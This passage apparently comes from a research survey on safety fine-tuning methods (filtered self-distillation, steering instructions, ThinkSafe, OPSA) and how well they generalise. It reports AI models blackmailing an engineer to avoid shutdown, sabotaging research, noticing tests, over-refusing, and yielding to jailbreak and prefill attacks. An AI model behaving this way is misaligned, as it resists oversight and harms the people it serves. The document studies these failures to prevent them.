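The model still has to get the basic skills from some part of its training. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning left out a third of the basic skills, and the model did not recover them by itself. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning had taught it the basic ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. Their model learned shortcuts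 readily if it had seen rule applications in long chains, but not if it had seen a similar number scattered through the data.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of training produces new abilities. Ma and Anand (2026) studied program writing with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning creates the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning preserves this ability but doesn't extend it to longer combinations. In contrast, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that what models learned from reinforcement learning on Countdown carried over to larger puzzles and to solution structures absent from training.

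Combining known skills may also be easier than inventing a method. The models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) learned through reinforcement learning to combine programming skills that they could barely combine before, but they still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different solution.

### A few decisive words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a model can improve a lot by changing very few of its token choices. The study compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO. On 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write its own answers, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token.

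| How the answers were written | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Untrained model, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens made up only about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain. The word "Alright", which usually began the trained model's answers, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The borrowed tokens changed the text that followed them, and the answers became almost twice as long.

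These results offer some support to both sides of the dispute. The untrained model wrote 96% of the successful answers, so it evidently had most of the skill. But it did not reliably make the decisive choices. Zhang and colleagues tried a form of sharpening, which makes the model's already likely choices more likely, and found no consistent improvement on the competition problems. When they forced the same opening word and used the untrained model's most probable token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

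This suggests that in filtered fine-tuning, the judge has to contribute something that the model's own confidence does not. An answer checker could select the decisive choices whenever they occur in the samples it accepts. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filtered training would lead the model to make those choices habitually.

### Making safe answers reliable

Safety training often requires less new behaviour than these experiments do. Llama 3 gave at least one harmless answer to nearly all of the disguised requests that Gupta and colleagues used, so the problem was only that it did not answer harmlessly every time. Filtered fine-tuning could address this even if it can only amplify behaviour the model already has.

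Making a model refuse only the right requests is harder. Suppose a model cannot distinguish a disguised attack from a harmless request that resembles it, and refuses each half the time. A judge that can tell them apart keeps refusals of the attack and helpful answers to the harmless request. Because the model sees the two requests as the same, these training examples contradict each other. If there are equal numbers of each, the model fits them best by continuing to refuse both requests half the time, and if it is trained only on the attacks, it fits them best by always refusing both.

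The over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues found after training on jailbreaks alone may be a milder version of this, though they did not measure whether the model could tell the two kinds of request apart.

Filtering for safety therefore depends on the model already being able to detect harm, at least weakly. The judge's verdicts carry information about which requests are dangerous, and enough examples might train the model to act on a cue that it already detects but that rarely affects its responses. Training it to detect a new cue is much harder, and the experiments with filtered fine-tuning give little reason to expect that to work.

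Some safe answers also require several skills at once. A good reply to a disguised request may involve recognising the disguise, working out which details would be dangerous, leaving those out, and still helping with the legitimate part. A model might do each of these on simpler prompts but seldom do all four together. The composition studies did not test safety behaviour, but they suggest including prompts that require all the skills together, instead of relying on practising each one separately.

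Combining skills can also cause problems for developers. If a model can combine separately learned skills in ways that never appeared among its samples, no judge will have inspected the resulting behaviour, and developers will not find it by reading the training data.

If a model never shows the desired behaviour during sampling, the judge has nothing to select, just as STaR had nothing to train on when GPT-2 failed at sums. Gandhi and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for Llama by first using other training to teach it the missing habits. Developers can also add instructions to the prompt during sampling to draw out the behaviour, which takes less work than extra training.

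## Using added instructions and rewriting to obtain better samples

Developers can make good answers more common by changing the prompt while they sample. In the fake bank message example, they might add a steering instruction, a sentence telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They then delete the instruction and train the model on the original request paired with the answer. If this works, the model responds to the bare request as though the instruction were still there. Anthropic researchers described an early version without a judge in 2021 and called it context distillation. With a harmful instruction, the method will teach bad behaviour just as readily.

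Adding a steering instruction $s$ changes the sampling distribution from $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(y \mid s, x)$, and the model is trained to match the new distribution restricted to accepted answers. The table illustrates the instruction's effect on the four answers with made-up figures.

| Answer | Bare request | Bare request, filtered | With instruction | With instruction, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
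| A (complies) | 40% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| B (complies with a warning) | 10% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| C (good refusal) | 30% | 60% | 90% | 94% |
| D (disguised compliance) | 20% | 40% | 6% | 6% |

The acceptance rate rises from 0.5 to 0.96, so the developers discard fewer samples. Filtering alone doubles both C and D and can't change their ratio, because the judge accepts both. With the instruction, C more than triples and D becomes rarer. The instruction helps most with requests that the model almost never refuses. If an acceptable answer has a probability of 0.0001 on the bare request and 0.5 with the instruction, developers need two samples on average instead of 10,000.

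Rewriting works in a similar way. The developers show the model its own bad answer, ask for a better one, and train on the original request paired with the new answer. The added text is the first answer and the request to improve it.

### Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment

In the first stage of *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model rewrite its own answers. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. They asked it to criticise each answer according to a principle drawn at random from a short list (the "constitution") and then revise the answer, repeating this four times per request. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

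This stage had no judge to reject bad revisions. The researchers found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals, and most of the improvement came from the first revision. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. Anthropic therefore used reinforcement learning in the second stage, with a model instead of people judging harmlessness.

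In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), a reasoning model with no safety training received a request along with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning before answering. A second reasoning model, which also had the policy, scored the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned on the high-scoring examples, including the reasoning, so that the model would learn to recall the policy and apply it unprompted.

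To reduce noise, OpenAI had the judge score each answer several times and used the lowest score. This makes doubtful answers much less likely to pass. If D has a 70% chance of passing one check, it has a 34% chance of passing three independent checks, while an answer with a 95% chance of passing one has an 86% chance of passing all three.

Reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning here too. In OpenAI's tests, each improved safety on its own, and combining them worked best. The recipes for GPT-5 and Reflection's models have the same outline, and Anthropic's researchers also tried adding text to the system prompt while sampling Claude in honeypot scenarios. None of this work separates the effect of the steering instruction from the effect of the filter.

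### ThinkSafe

Lee and colleagues come closer to isolating it. Their method, ThinkSafe, rests on the idea that a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply, because its training favours following instructions. They took harmful and harmless requests from the SafeChain dataset and put two sentences before each harmful one: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They added nothing to the harmless requests. The model answered each prompt once, and Llama Guard 3 discarded the answers it labelled unsafe. They then trained the model on the remaining answers, with the added sentences removed from the prompts.

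They tested Qwen3 models and R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's answers. Their safety average is the mean of four percentages: the rates of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests, and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A lower average is better.

| Model | Safety average, before | After | Reasoning accuracy, before | After | Steered answers rejected by the guard |
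|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 4.84% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 3.29% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6% | 5.1% | 74.5% | 77.2% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6% | 4.5% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 0.16% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% | 57.3% | 12.86% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 2.93% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 0.48% |

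Refusals on XSTest rose by at most two points. The method also worked on two Qwen3 models, where the safety average fell from 17.4% to 3.0% at 14 billion parameters and from 19.7% to 5.6% at 32 billion.

The last column shows that the filter rejected very few answers. On Qwen3 8B, Llama Guard rejected about one in 600 answers to harmful requests, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the instruction. Replacing Llama Guard with another classifier, WildGuard, gave almost the same results, as one would expect if the filter hardly matters.

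To test the instruction's effect, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment without it. Qwen3 8B ended with a safety average of 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. But this baseline also used a much stricter filter, which kept a prompt only if Llama Guard passed all five sampled answers, so mostly easy prompts remained. The gap between 21.3% and 4.5% therefore reflects both the instruction and the stricter filter. A fairer baseline would have kept one accepted answer for every prompt that had any. Filtering without an instruction can do better, as Gupta and colleagues showed with Llama 3 8B, though it caused many needless refusals.

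The scoring also calls for caution, because Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the answers on all three sets of harmful requests. If it mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a safe one, that kind of answer could enter the training data and go uncounted in the results. Filtering with WildGuard doesn't rule out uncounted harmful answers, because Llama Guard still did the scoring.

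On Qwen3 0.6B, the instruction worked equally well when placed after the request, but safety was worse when it asked the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing. Keeping the model's reasoning in the refusals was important for the larger R1-Distill models. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training answers, the 8B model's safety average worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning accuracy fell by more than three points. On Qwen3 0.6B, removing it improved safety slightly but still hurt reasoning accuracy.

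### How far the instruction distorts the target

Of all distributions over accepted answers, filtering alone gives the one closest to the starting model. Adding a steering instruction means this is no longer guaranteed on harmful requests, but Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting distortion. The distortion depends on the ratio of each accepted answer's probability with the instruction to its probability without it. If this ratio is the same for every accepted answer, the instruction raises the acceptance rate without changing the mix of accepted answers. The more the ratios vary, the more the mix can change.

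Let $V$ be the variance of the ratios divided by the square of their mean, with each answer weighted by its share of the unsteered accepted distribution. The KL divergence of the steered target from the unsteered one is at most $\log(1 + V)$. In the example, the ratio is 3 for C and 0.3 for D, so $V = 0.47$ and the bound is 0.39 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.30 nats. A higher acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a small $V$, because an instruction could make a single stock refusal nearly certain.

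Distortion can be an improvement, as in the example, where it comes from making the disguised phishing message rarer. But a plain instruction to refuse can also make careful answers rarer, such as those that decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. The bound measures only distance from the old model, so it does not distinguish between these changes.

Training on another model's answers instead introduces its own distortion, which can be large even when the models are about the same size. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on steered answers from R1-Distill 1.5B.

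### Comparison with methods that keep sampling

ThinkSafe collects its samples once. Lee and colleagues compared it with two methods that draw new samples throughout training, but only on their smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. One was GRPO, with a reward that included Llama Guard's confidence that an answer was safe. The other was on-policy self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model is given the refusal instruction and supplies a target for every token the training model generates.

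| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2% | 45.0% | none |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The version with a KL term trains the model on harmless requests to match the original model's full next-token probabilities, rather than just the tokens the original model sampled. This brought reasoning accuracy slightly above its level before training and added less than half an hour of computing time.

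GRPO's poor safety result is hard to interpret because GRPO sampled from the requests without the instruction, so the comparison changes both the learning method and the source of good answers. On-policy self-distillation did have the instruction, but it took twelve times as many hours as ThinkSafe to reach a safety average within a point of ThinkSafe's. On this evidence, scoring every token is hardly worth the extra time.

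### Scoring every token

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a version called OPSA. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. In OPSA, the model answers the request without any added text. A frozen copy is then given the same request with added text, followed by the model's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. If the request is harmful, the added text instructs the copy to refuse; if it is harmless, the text instructs the copy to be helpful and forbids refusing.

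Suppose the model begins its answer to the phishing request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I" (as in "I won't") 20% of the time, while the frozen copy gives them 5% and 95%. OPSA averages the KL divergences in the two directions, which gives 1.6 nats, so this position produces a strong correction. Later in the answer, both versions may put nearly all their probability on "the" as the next word, and that position adds almost nothing.

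OPSA has no judge and rejects nothing, so it isn't rejection-sampled self-distillation, but it uses information about individual words that a verdict on a whole answer leaves out. A filter would discard sample A, so the model would learn nothing from it, whereas OPSA uses the sample to train the model on which words to change and what to write instead. Even when a filter accepts a sample, ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in it, whether or not the word had anything to do with safety.

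With unlimited data and a perfect fit, OPSA would reproduce the model's behaviour with the instruction in place. If both methods use the same instruction and the filter rejects almost nothing, ThinkSafe has almost the same target on harmful requests. In practice, the two methods train on different text. ThinkSafe's examples mostly refuse from the start, while OPSA's samples include answers that have begun to comply, and the model learns from the frozen copy how to turn back.

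#### Results and the early decision to comply

Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts, updating all of each model's parameters. Their safety score is 100% minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for needless refusals.

| Model | Safety, ThinkSafe | Safety, OPSA | Reasoning before training | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
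| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.7% | 88.2% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.9% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 96.4% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 69.2% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 90.8% | 93.1% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

OPSA's safety lead over ThinkSafe averages four points but nearly disappears on Qwen3 8B, where ThinkSafe gave fewer harmful answers. The two also differ in more than their learning method. OPSA's frozen copy was instructed to be helpful on harmless requests, while ThinkSafe sampled its answers to those requests with no added text. That could explain some of the difference in needless refusals.

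To see where in an answer the safety text has the most effect, Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between Qwen3 0.6B with and without that text on 500 of the model's own answers to harmful requests. The divergence peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. Some of the largest values were on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and on formatting marks that begin a structured document. OPSA reduced this early divergence more than ThinkSafe did, partly because OPSA trains directly on this kind of divergence and ThinkSafe does not.

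Tests with prefilled answers are better evidence. In these attacks, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. They succeeded 14.3% of the time against R1-Distill 1.5B after ThinkSafe and 3.6% of the time after OPSA. None succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B or 8B after OPSA. Lee and colleagues also found evidence that the opening matters. Training Qwen3 8B only to start its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first" improved its safety average from 19.6% to 11.5% (lower is safer), about half of ThinkSafe's improvement.

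Other attacks are less affected by the opening words. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Repeated attempts also remain a problem. After OPSA, human-written jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3 8B only 0.7% of the time, but at least one of them worked for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested, compared with 91% after ThinkSafe.

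#### A rerun with different rankings

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for ThinkSafe and OPSA alongside GRPO and a refinement of their own. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, according to Llama Guard. The second is the share of harmless requests it did not fully answer.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | R1-Distill 7B |
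|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% / 0.2% | 71.4% / 1.2% | 45.2% / 1.4% |
| GRPO | 83.7% / 13.4% | 95.1% / 7.4% | 85.4% / 8.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% / 2.6% | 93.0% / 2.8% | 70.4% / 4.2% |
| OPSA | 88.7% / 10.6% | 96.7% / 6.4% | 93.4% / 12.6% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% / 6.2% | 98.1% / 6.2% | 96.1% / 14.6% |

GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe on all three models, whereas Lee and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3 0.6B. OPSA was safer still, but it failed to fully answer two to four times as many harmless requests as ThinkSafe, and its reasoning scores were within about a point of ThinkSafe's. OPSA's safety advantage therefore appears in both studies, but the advantages in helpfulness and reasoning that Fu and colleagues reported depend on the setup. One likely reason is that the standard ThinkSafe code updates only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), which changes the model less. ThinkSafe's main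 advantage here is that it causes few needless refusals.

Liu and colleagues also found two weaknesses in scoring every token. The first is that the frozen copy becomes less able to correct an answer as the unsafe opening gets longer. Some of this decline is inevitable, because a later refusal doesn't remove instructions already in the answer. To address this, they train on short answers at first and allow longer ones as the model improves.

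The other weakness is that most of the divergence is unrelated to safety. The added text also changes the copy's style, and tokens relevant to safety, such as a switch from "First" to "But", accounted for 7.3% of the divergence. Training Qwen3 1.7B on those tokens alone, fewer than ten per answer, raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 83.5% to 89.2%, with slightly better reasoning. Training on the same number of tokens chosen by the size of their divergence worked less well. Liu and colleagues found the relevant tokens by having a language model compile word lists from a written rubric, so the method again relies on a judge, this time to select words instead of answers.

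### What the added text has to supply

Unlike plain filtering, these methods don't require developers to wait for a rare good answer, and the target can favour some acceptable answers over others. But someone has to write text that brings out the right behaviour, and the result depends heavily on how well they write it.

Fu and colleagues measured this dependence with the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests on which the added text changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. The candidate instruction "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently" flipped 11% of answers on Qwen3 0.6B, and training with it gave a safety score of 64%. The strongest of the three instructions they trained with flipped 78% and gave a score of 84%. In their results, refusals on one set of harmless requests averaged 0.3% with the weak instruction and 23.5% with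 the strong one, although they report no corresponding rise in over-refusal.

The strong instruction also forbids offering "a safer or educational version" of the request. That rules out answer C, the good refusal in the phishing example, because it offers to show the user how to spot fake messages. Training on samples from this instruction, which scores best on harmful requests, may therefore teach the model to refuse curtly where a more helpful answer would be safe.

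ThinkSafe and OPSA also require developers to sort requests into harmful and harmless before sampling. Mistakes at this stage are hard for a safety filter to catch. If a harmless request is labeled harmful, the added instruction makes the model refuse, Llama Guard accepts the refusal, and the model trains on an over-refusal. As with plain filtering, the trained model also has to tell the two kinds of request apart by itself.

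A written policy can replace some of the sorting by describing which requests to refuse and how to handle the others. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a safety policy as the added text for a method much like OPSA. They had a strong model write requests that would violate the policy, and kept those where the policy changed the trained model's behaviour most. With the same training budget, Qwen2.5 7B resisted 88% of WildJailbreak attacks when trained on these requests, compared with 74% when the requests were selected at random.

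Another experiment tested whether training adds anything beyond the policy text by comparing the trained model with the original model when the policy stayed in the prompt.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, average of four tests | Harmless XSTest requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Original model with the policy in its prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Trained model, no policy in its prompt | 7.0% | 88.8% |

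The trained model was safer and more helpful than the model reading the policy, so training did more than reproduce the effect of reading it. This is possibly because the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the model in training, not a frozen one, so it improved too. However, Liu and colleagues found that students could also outperform a frozen teacher. When they replaced the teacher with the newly trained model every 100 steps, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

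Added text still relies on abilities the model already has. Lee and colleagues assume that the model can recognise harm and knows how to refuse, and they warn that a base model with no safety training may lack these abilities. Even when explicitly told to refuse, one of their chat models, R1-Distill 1.5B, gave answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe to about one in eight harmful requests. ThinkSafe also improved this model the least. For models that lack these abilities, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a teacher's answers or reinforcement learning.

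## How far training on filtered safe answers carries over

Most of the safety tests described so far used requests similar to those in the training data. After release, a model is also used in situations that its developers didn't think to include in training. Kutasov and colleagues studied this gap on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One of the training sets they compared came from rejection-sampled self-distillation with no steering instruction or rewriting.

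### Honeypots for testing and for training

The main measure is the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot evaluations, which test for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It reads company emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, a larger model in the same family, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

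The training scenarios had a similar structure, with a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, the model assesses damage to fishing vessels and will soon compete with another AI system for all the repair work in the region. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging the other system through its diagnostic interface.

Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 filtered transcripts cut misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%, even though each transcript showed an AI declining a temptation very similar to the ones tested.

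Filtering by scores from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model used in its reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model, like Claude at the time, was a poor guide to good behavior in such situations.

Steering instructions helped much more. The researchers tried several sets, on themes such as honesty, transparency and deference to human judgement. The best set combined most of these themes, describing an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation.

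| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, best steering instruction, filtered (29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Same, larger set (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

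### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The advice data in the lower rows look quite unlike the tests. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice, without using tools. One user responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests letting automation act without approval only for small, easily reversed measures.

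Three million tokens of the "difficult advice" data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of steered honeypot data, so the advice data was about 28 times as efficient per token. To produce it, Claude planned scenarios around sections of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then drafted and revised the prompts. It answered each prompt with a steering instruction, then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section of the constitution.

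Skipping the prompt revision made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewriting removed nearly all of the benefit, even though the steering instruction was still in use. An instruction that improves samples enough on one kind of prompt may therefore be too weak on another. The researchers also list no judge among their steps. The model itself produced the most efficient dataset in the study, but with rewriting in place of rejection.

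### Why plain filtering achieved so little

Training on about the same number of tokens of steered data cut misbehaviour to 3%, so the 15% result is unlikely to be due to fine-tuning that was too weak to change the model much. A difference in the number of examples does not explain the gap either, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts.

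Or perhaps the filter had little to remove. Kutasov and colleagues give the starting rate of misbehaviour for the tests but not for the training scenarios. If the model also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, the judge discarded about 2,800 transcripts for every 10,000 it kept, and the distribution of accepted transcripts was 0.25 nats from the starting model. If the rate was only 2%, the judge discarded about 200 and the distance was 0.02 nats. Training would then have been almost the same as training on unfiltered samples, which on average teaches the model nothing. A run on unfiltered transcripts would have shown how much the judge contributed, but the study doesn't report one.

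Another of the study's findings fits this explanation. The researchers also placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, and this reduced misbehaviour by more. Such an instruction makes good conduct less likely, so each good answer should produce a larger update.

Kutasov and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the plain answers showed the right action but not the reasons for it. They print one sample answer of each kind, and the model refuses to cheat in both. With the steering instruction, it lists its ethical obligations, including its opposition to deception, and looks for proper channels for objecting. Without the instruction, it focuses on the practical stakes and rejects sabotage in a single sentence. The effect of rewriting the advice fits this explanation too, since the rewriting aimed to bring the answers closer to the constitution's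 principles.

None of these comparisons changes only the reasons. An instruction or a rewrite can also change the tone, the action chosen and how much the answer differs from what the model usually writes. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could delete them from the steered answers and leave the actions unchanged, or replace them with neutral text of the same length, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with Countdown.

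The remaining possible explanation is that the model learned to behave well in the training scenarios but did not carry this over to the tests. Training on these scenarios can carry over, as it did with the steered data, but bare refusals might teach a narrower lesson than refusals that give reasons. For example, the model might learn only to leave a rival's diagnostic interface alone.

Measuring misbehaviour on fresh scenarios of the training kind, before and after training, would narrow things down:

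| Before training | After training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Still high | The model did not learn from the answers |
| High | Near zero | It learned, but the lesson did not carry over |
| Near zero | Near zero | The filter had little to remove |

Without those figures, the study's controls are mainly evidence against two explanations, weak fitting and too small a dataset. The other explanations remain open, and more than one may be true. The 15% result is good evidence that training on a large set of correctly filtered answers can help only a little, but it gives little indication of which part of the method failed.

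### Beyond the honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues also tested the trained models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. They call honeypot training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

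Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. After training on the artificial honeypots, its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned narrowly, but the later models differ from it in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

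The near-zero rate is open to doubt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay on research into models' inner workings, reports that Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The related talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers therefore steered it against this awareness during a pre-release audit. Training on thousands of artificial temptations might teach a model to spot them, though this is conjecture.

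Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates the company's alignment failures, which recently included cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

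#### From chat to tools

Similarity between training and test situations does not reliably predict whether the training will carry over. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard reinforcement learning from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. But training on the advice data, which also consisted only of chat, improved behaviour in honeypots that require tools.

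Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. That includes fiction with many badly behaved AIs, and a honeypot reads like the opening of a dramatic story. As evidence, they found that in one test Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They therefore tried to change those expectations directly by training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also studied Model Spec Midtraining, a related method that trains models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave. According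 to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, this method improves how later alignment training generalises.

The researchers also made a smaller change to reinforcement learning by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training. Like the documents, this method changes the situations and ideas the model meets in training, which filtering answers does not do.

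#### Evidence that targeted training can carry over

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods and data for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one problem and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

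This is evidence that targeted safety training can improve behavior beyond the test it targets. It supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic's broader audit examined, because each method still targeted a particular failure. The agents could also try many methods and keep the best, so the result does not show that a single pass of filtering would do as well.

### How deep into an answer the training reaches

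Safety training can also fail to carry over from the beginning of an answer to the rest of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no safety training. They measured how much the two versions of each model differed in their predictions for each token of harmful answers. The difference, measured as KL divergence, was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. In their analysis before and after OPSA training, Fu and colleagues also found the largest effects near the start.

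Two experiments show how much an answer's safety depends on its first words. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 dangerous requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any training. With Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The researchers also started the answers of Llama 2's chat version with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model then gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

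Qi and colleagues trace this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training seldom penalises the text that would follow one.

#### How a filter can leave the problem in place

The same reasoning applies to rejection-sampled self-distillation. Suppose a model opens half of its answers with "Sure" and complies in 99% of those, but refuses in all other cases. The judge accepts the refusals, which make up 50.5% of the answers, and only about 1% of the accepted answers open with "Sure" before refusing.

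Among the answers that pass the filter, every one that opens with "Sure" goes on to refuse, so a model that matched this distribution exactly would also refuse when a user forces it to open with "Sure". But the model can get within 0.05 nats of the distribution by opening with "Sure" only about 1% of the time and otherwise behaving as before. It would then give harmful answers about 1% of the time in ordinary use and 99% of the time when a user forces that opening.

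If an answer opens with usable harmful instructions, a judge that assesses the whole answer should reject it no matter how it ends. The training data will therefore contain no examples of the model recovering from such an opening.

#### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues built the missing examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own answers from before this training.

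| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised to break the model's safety training | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

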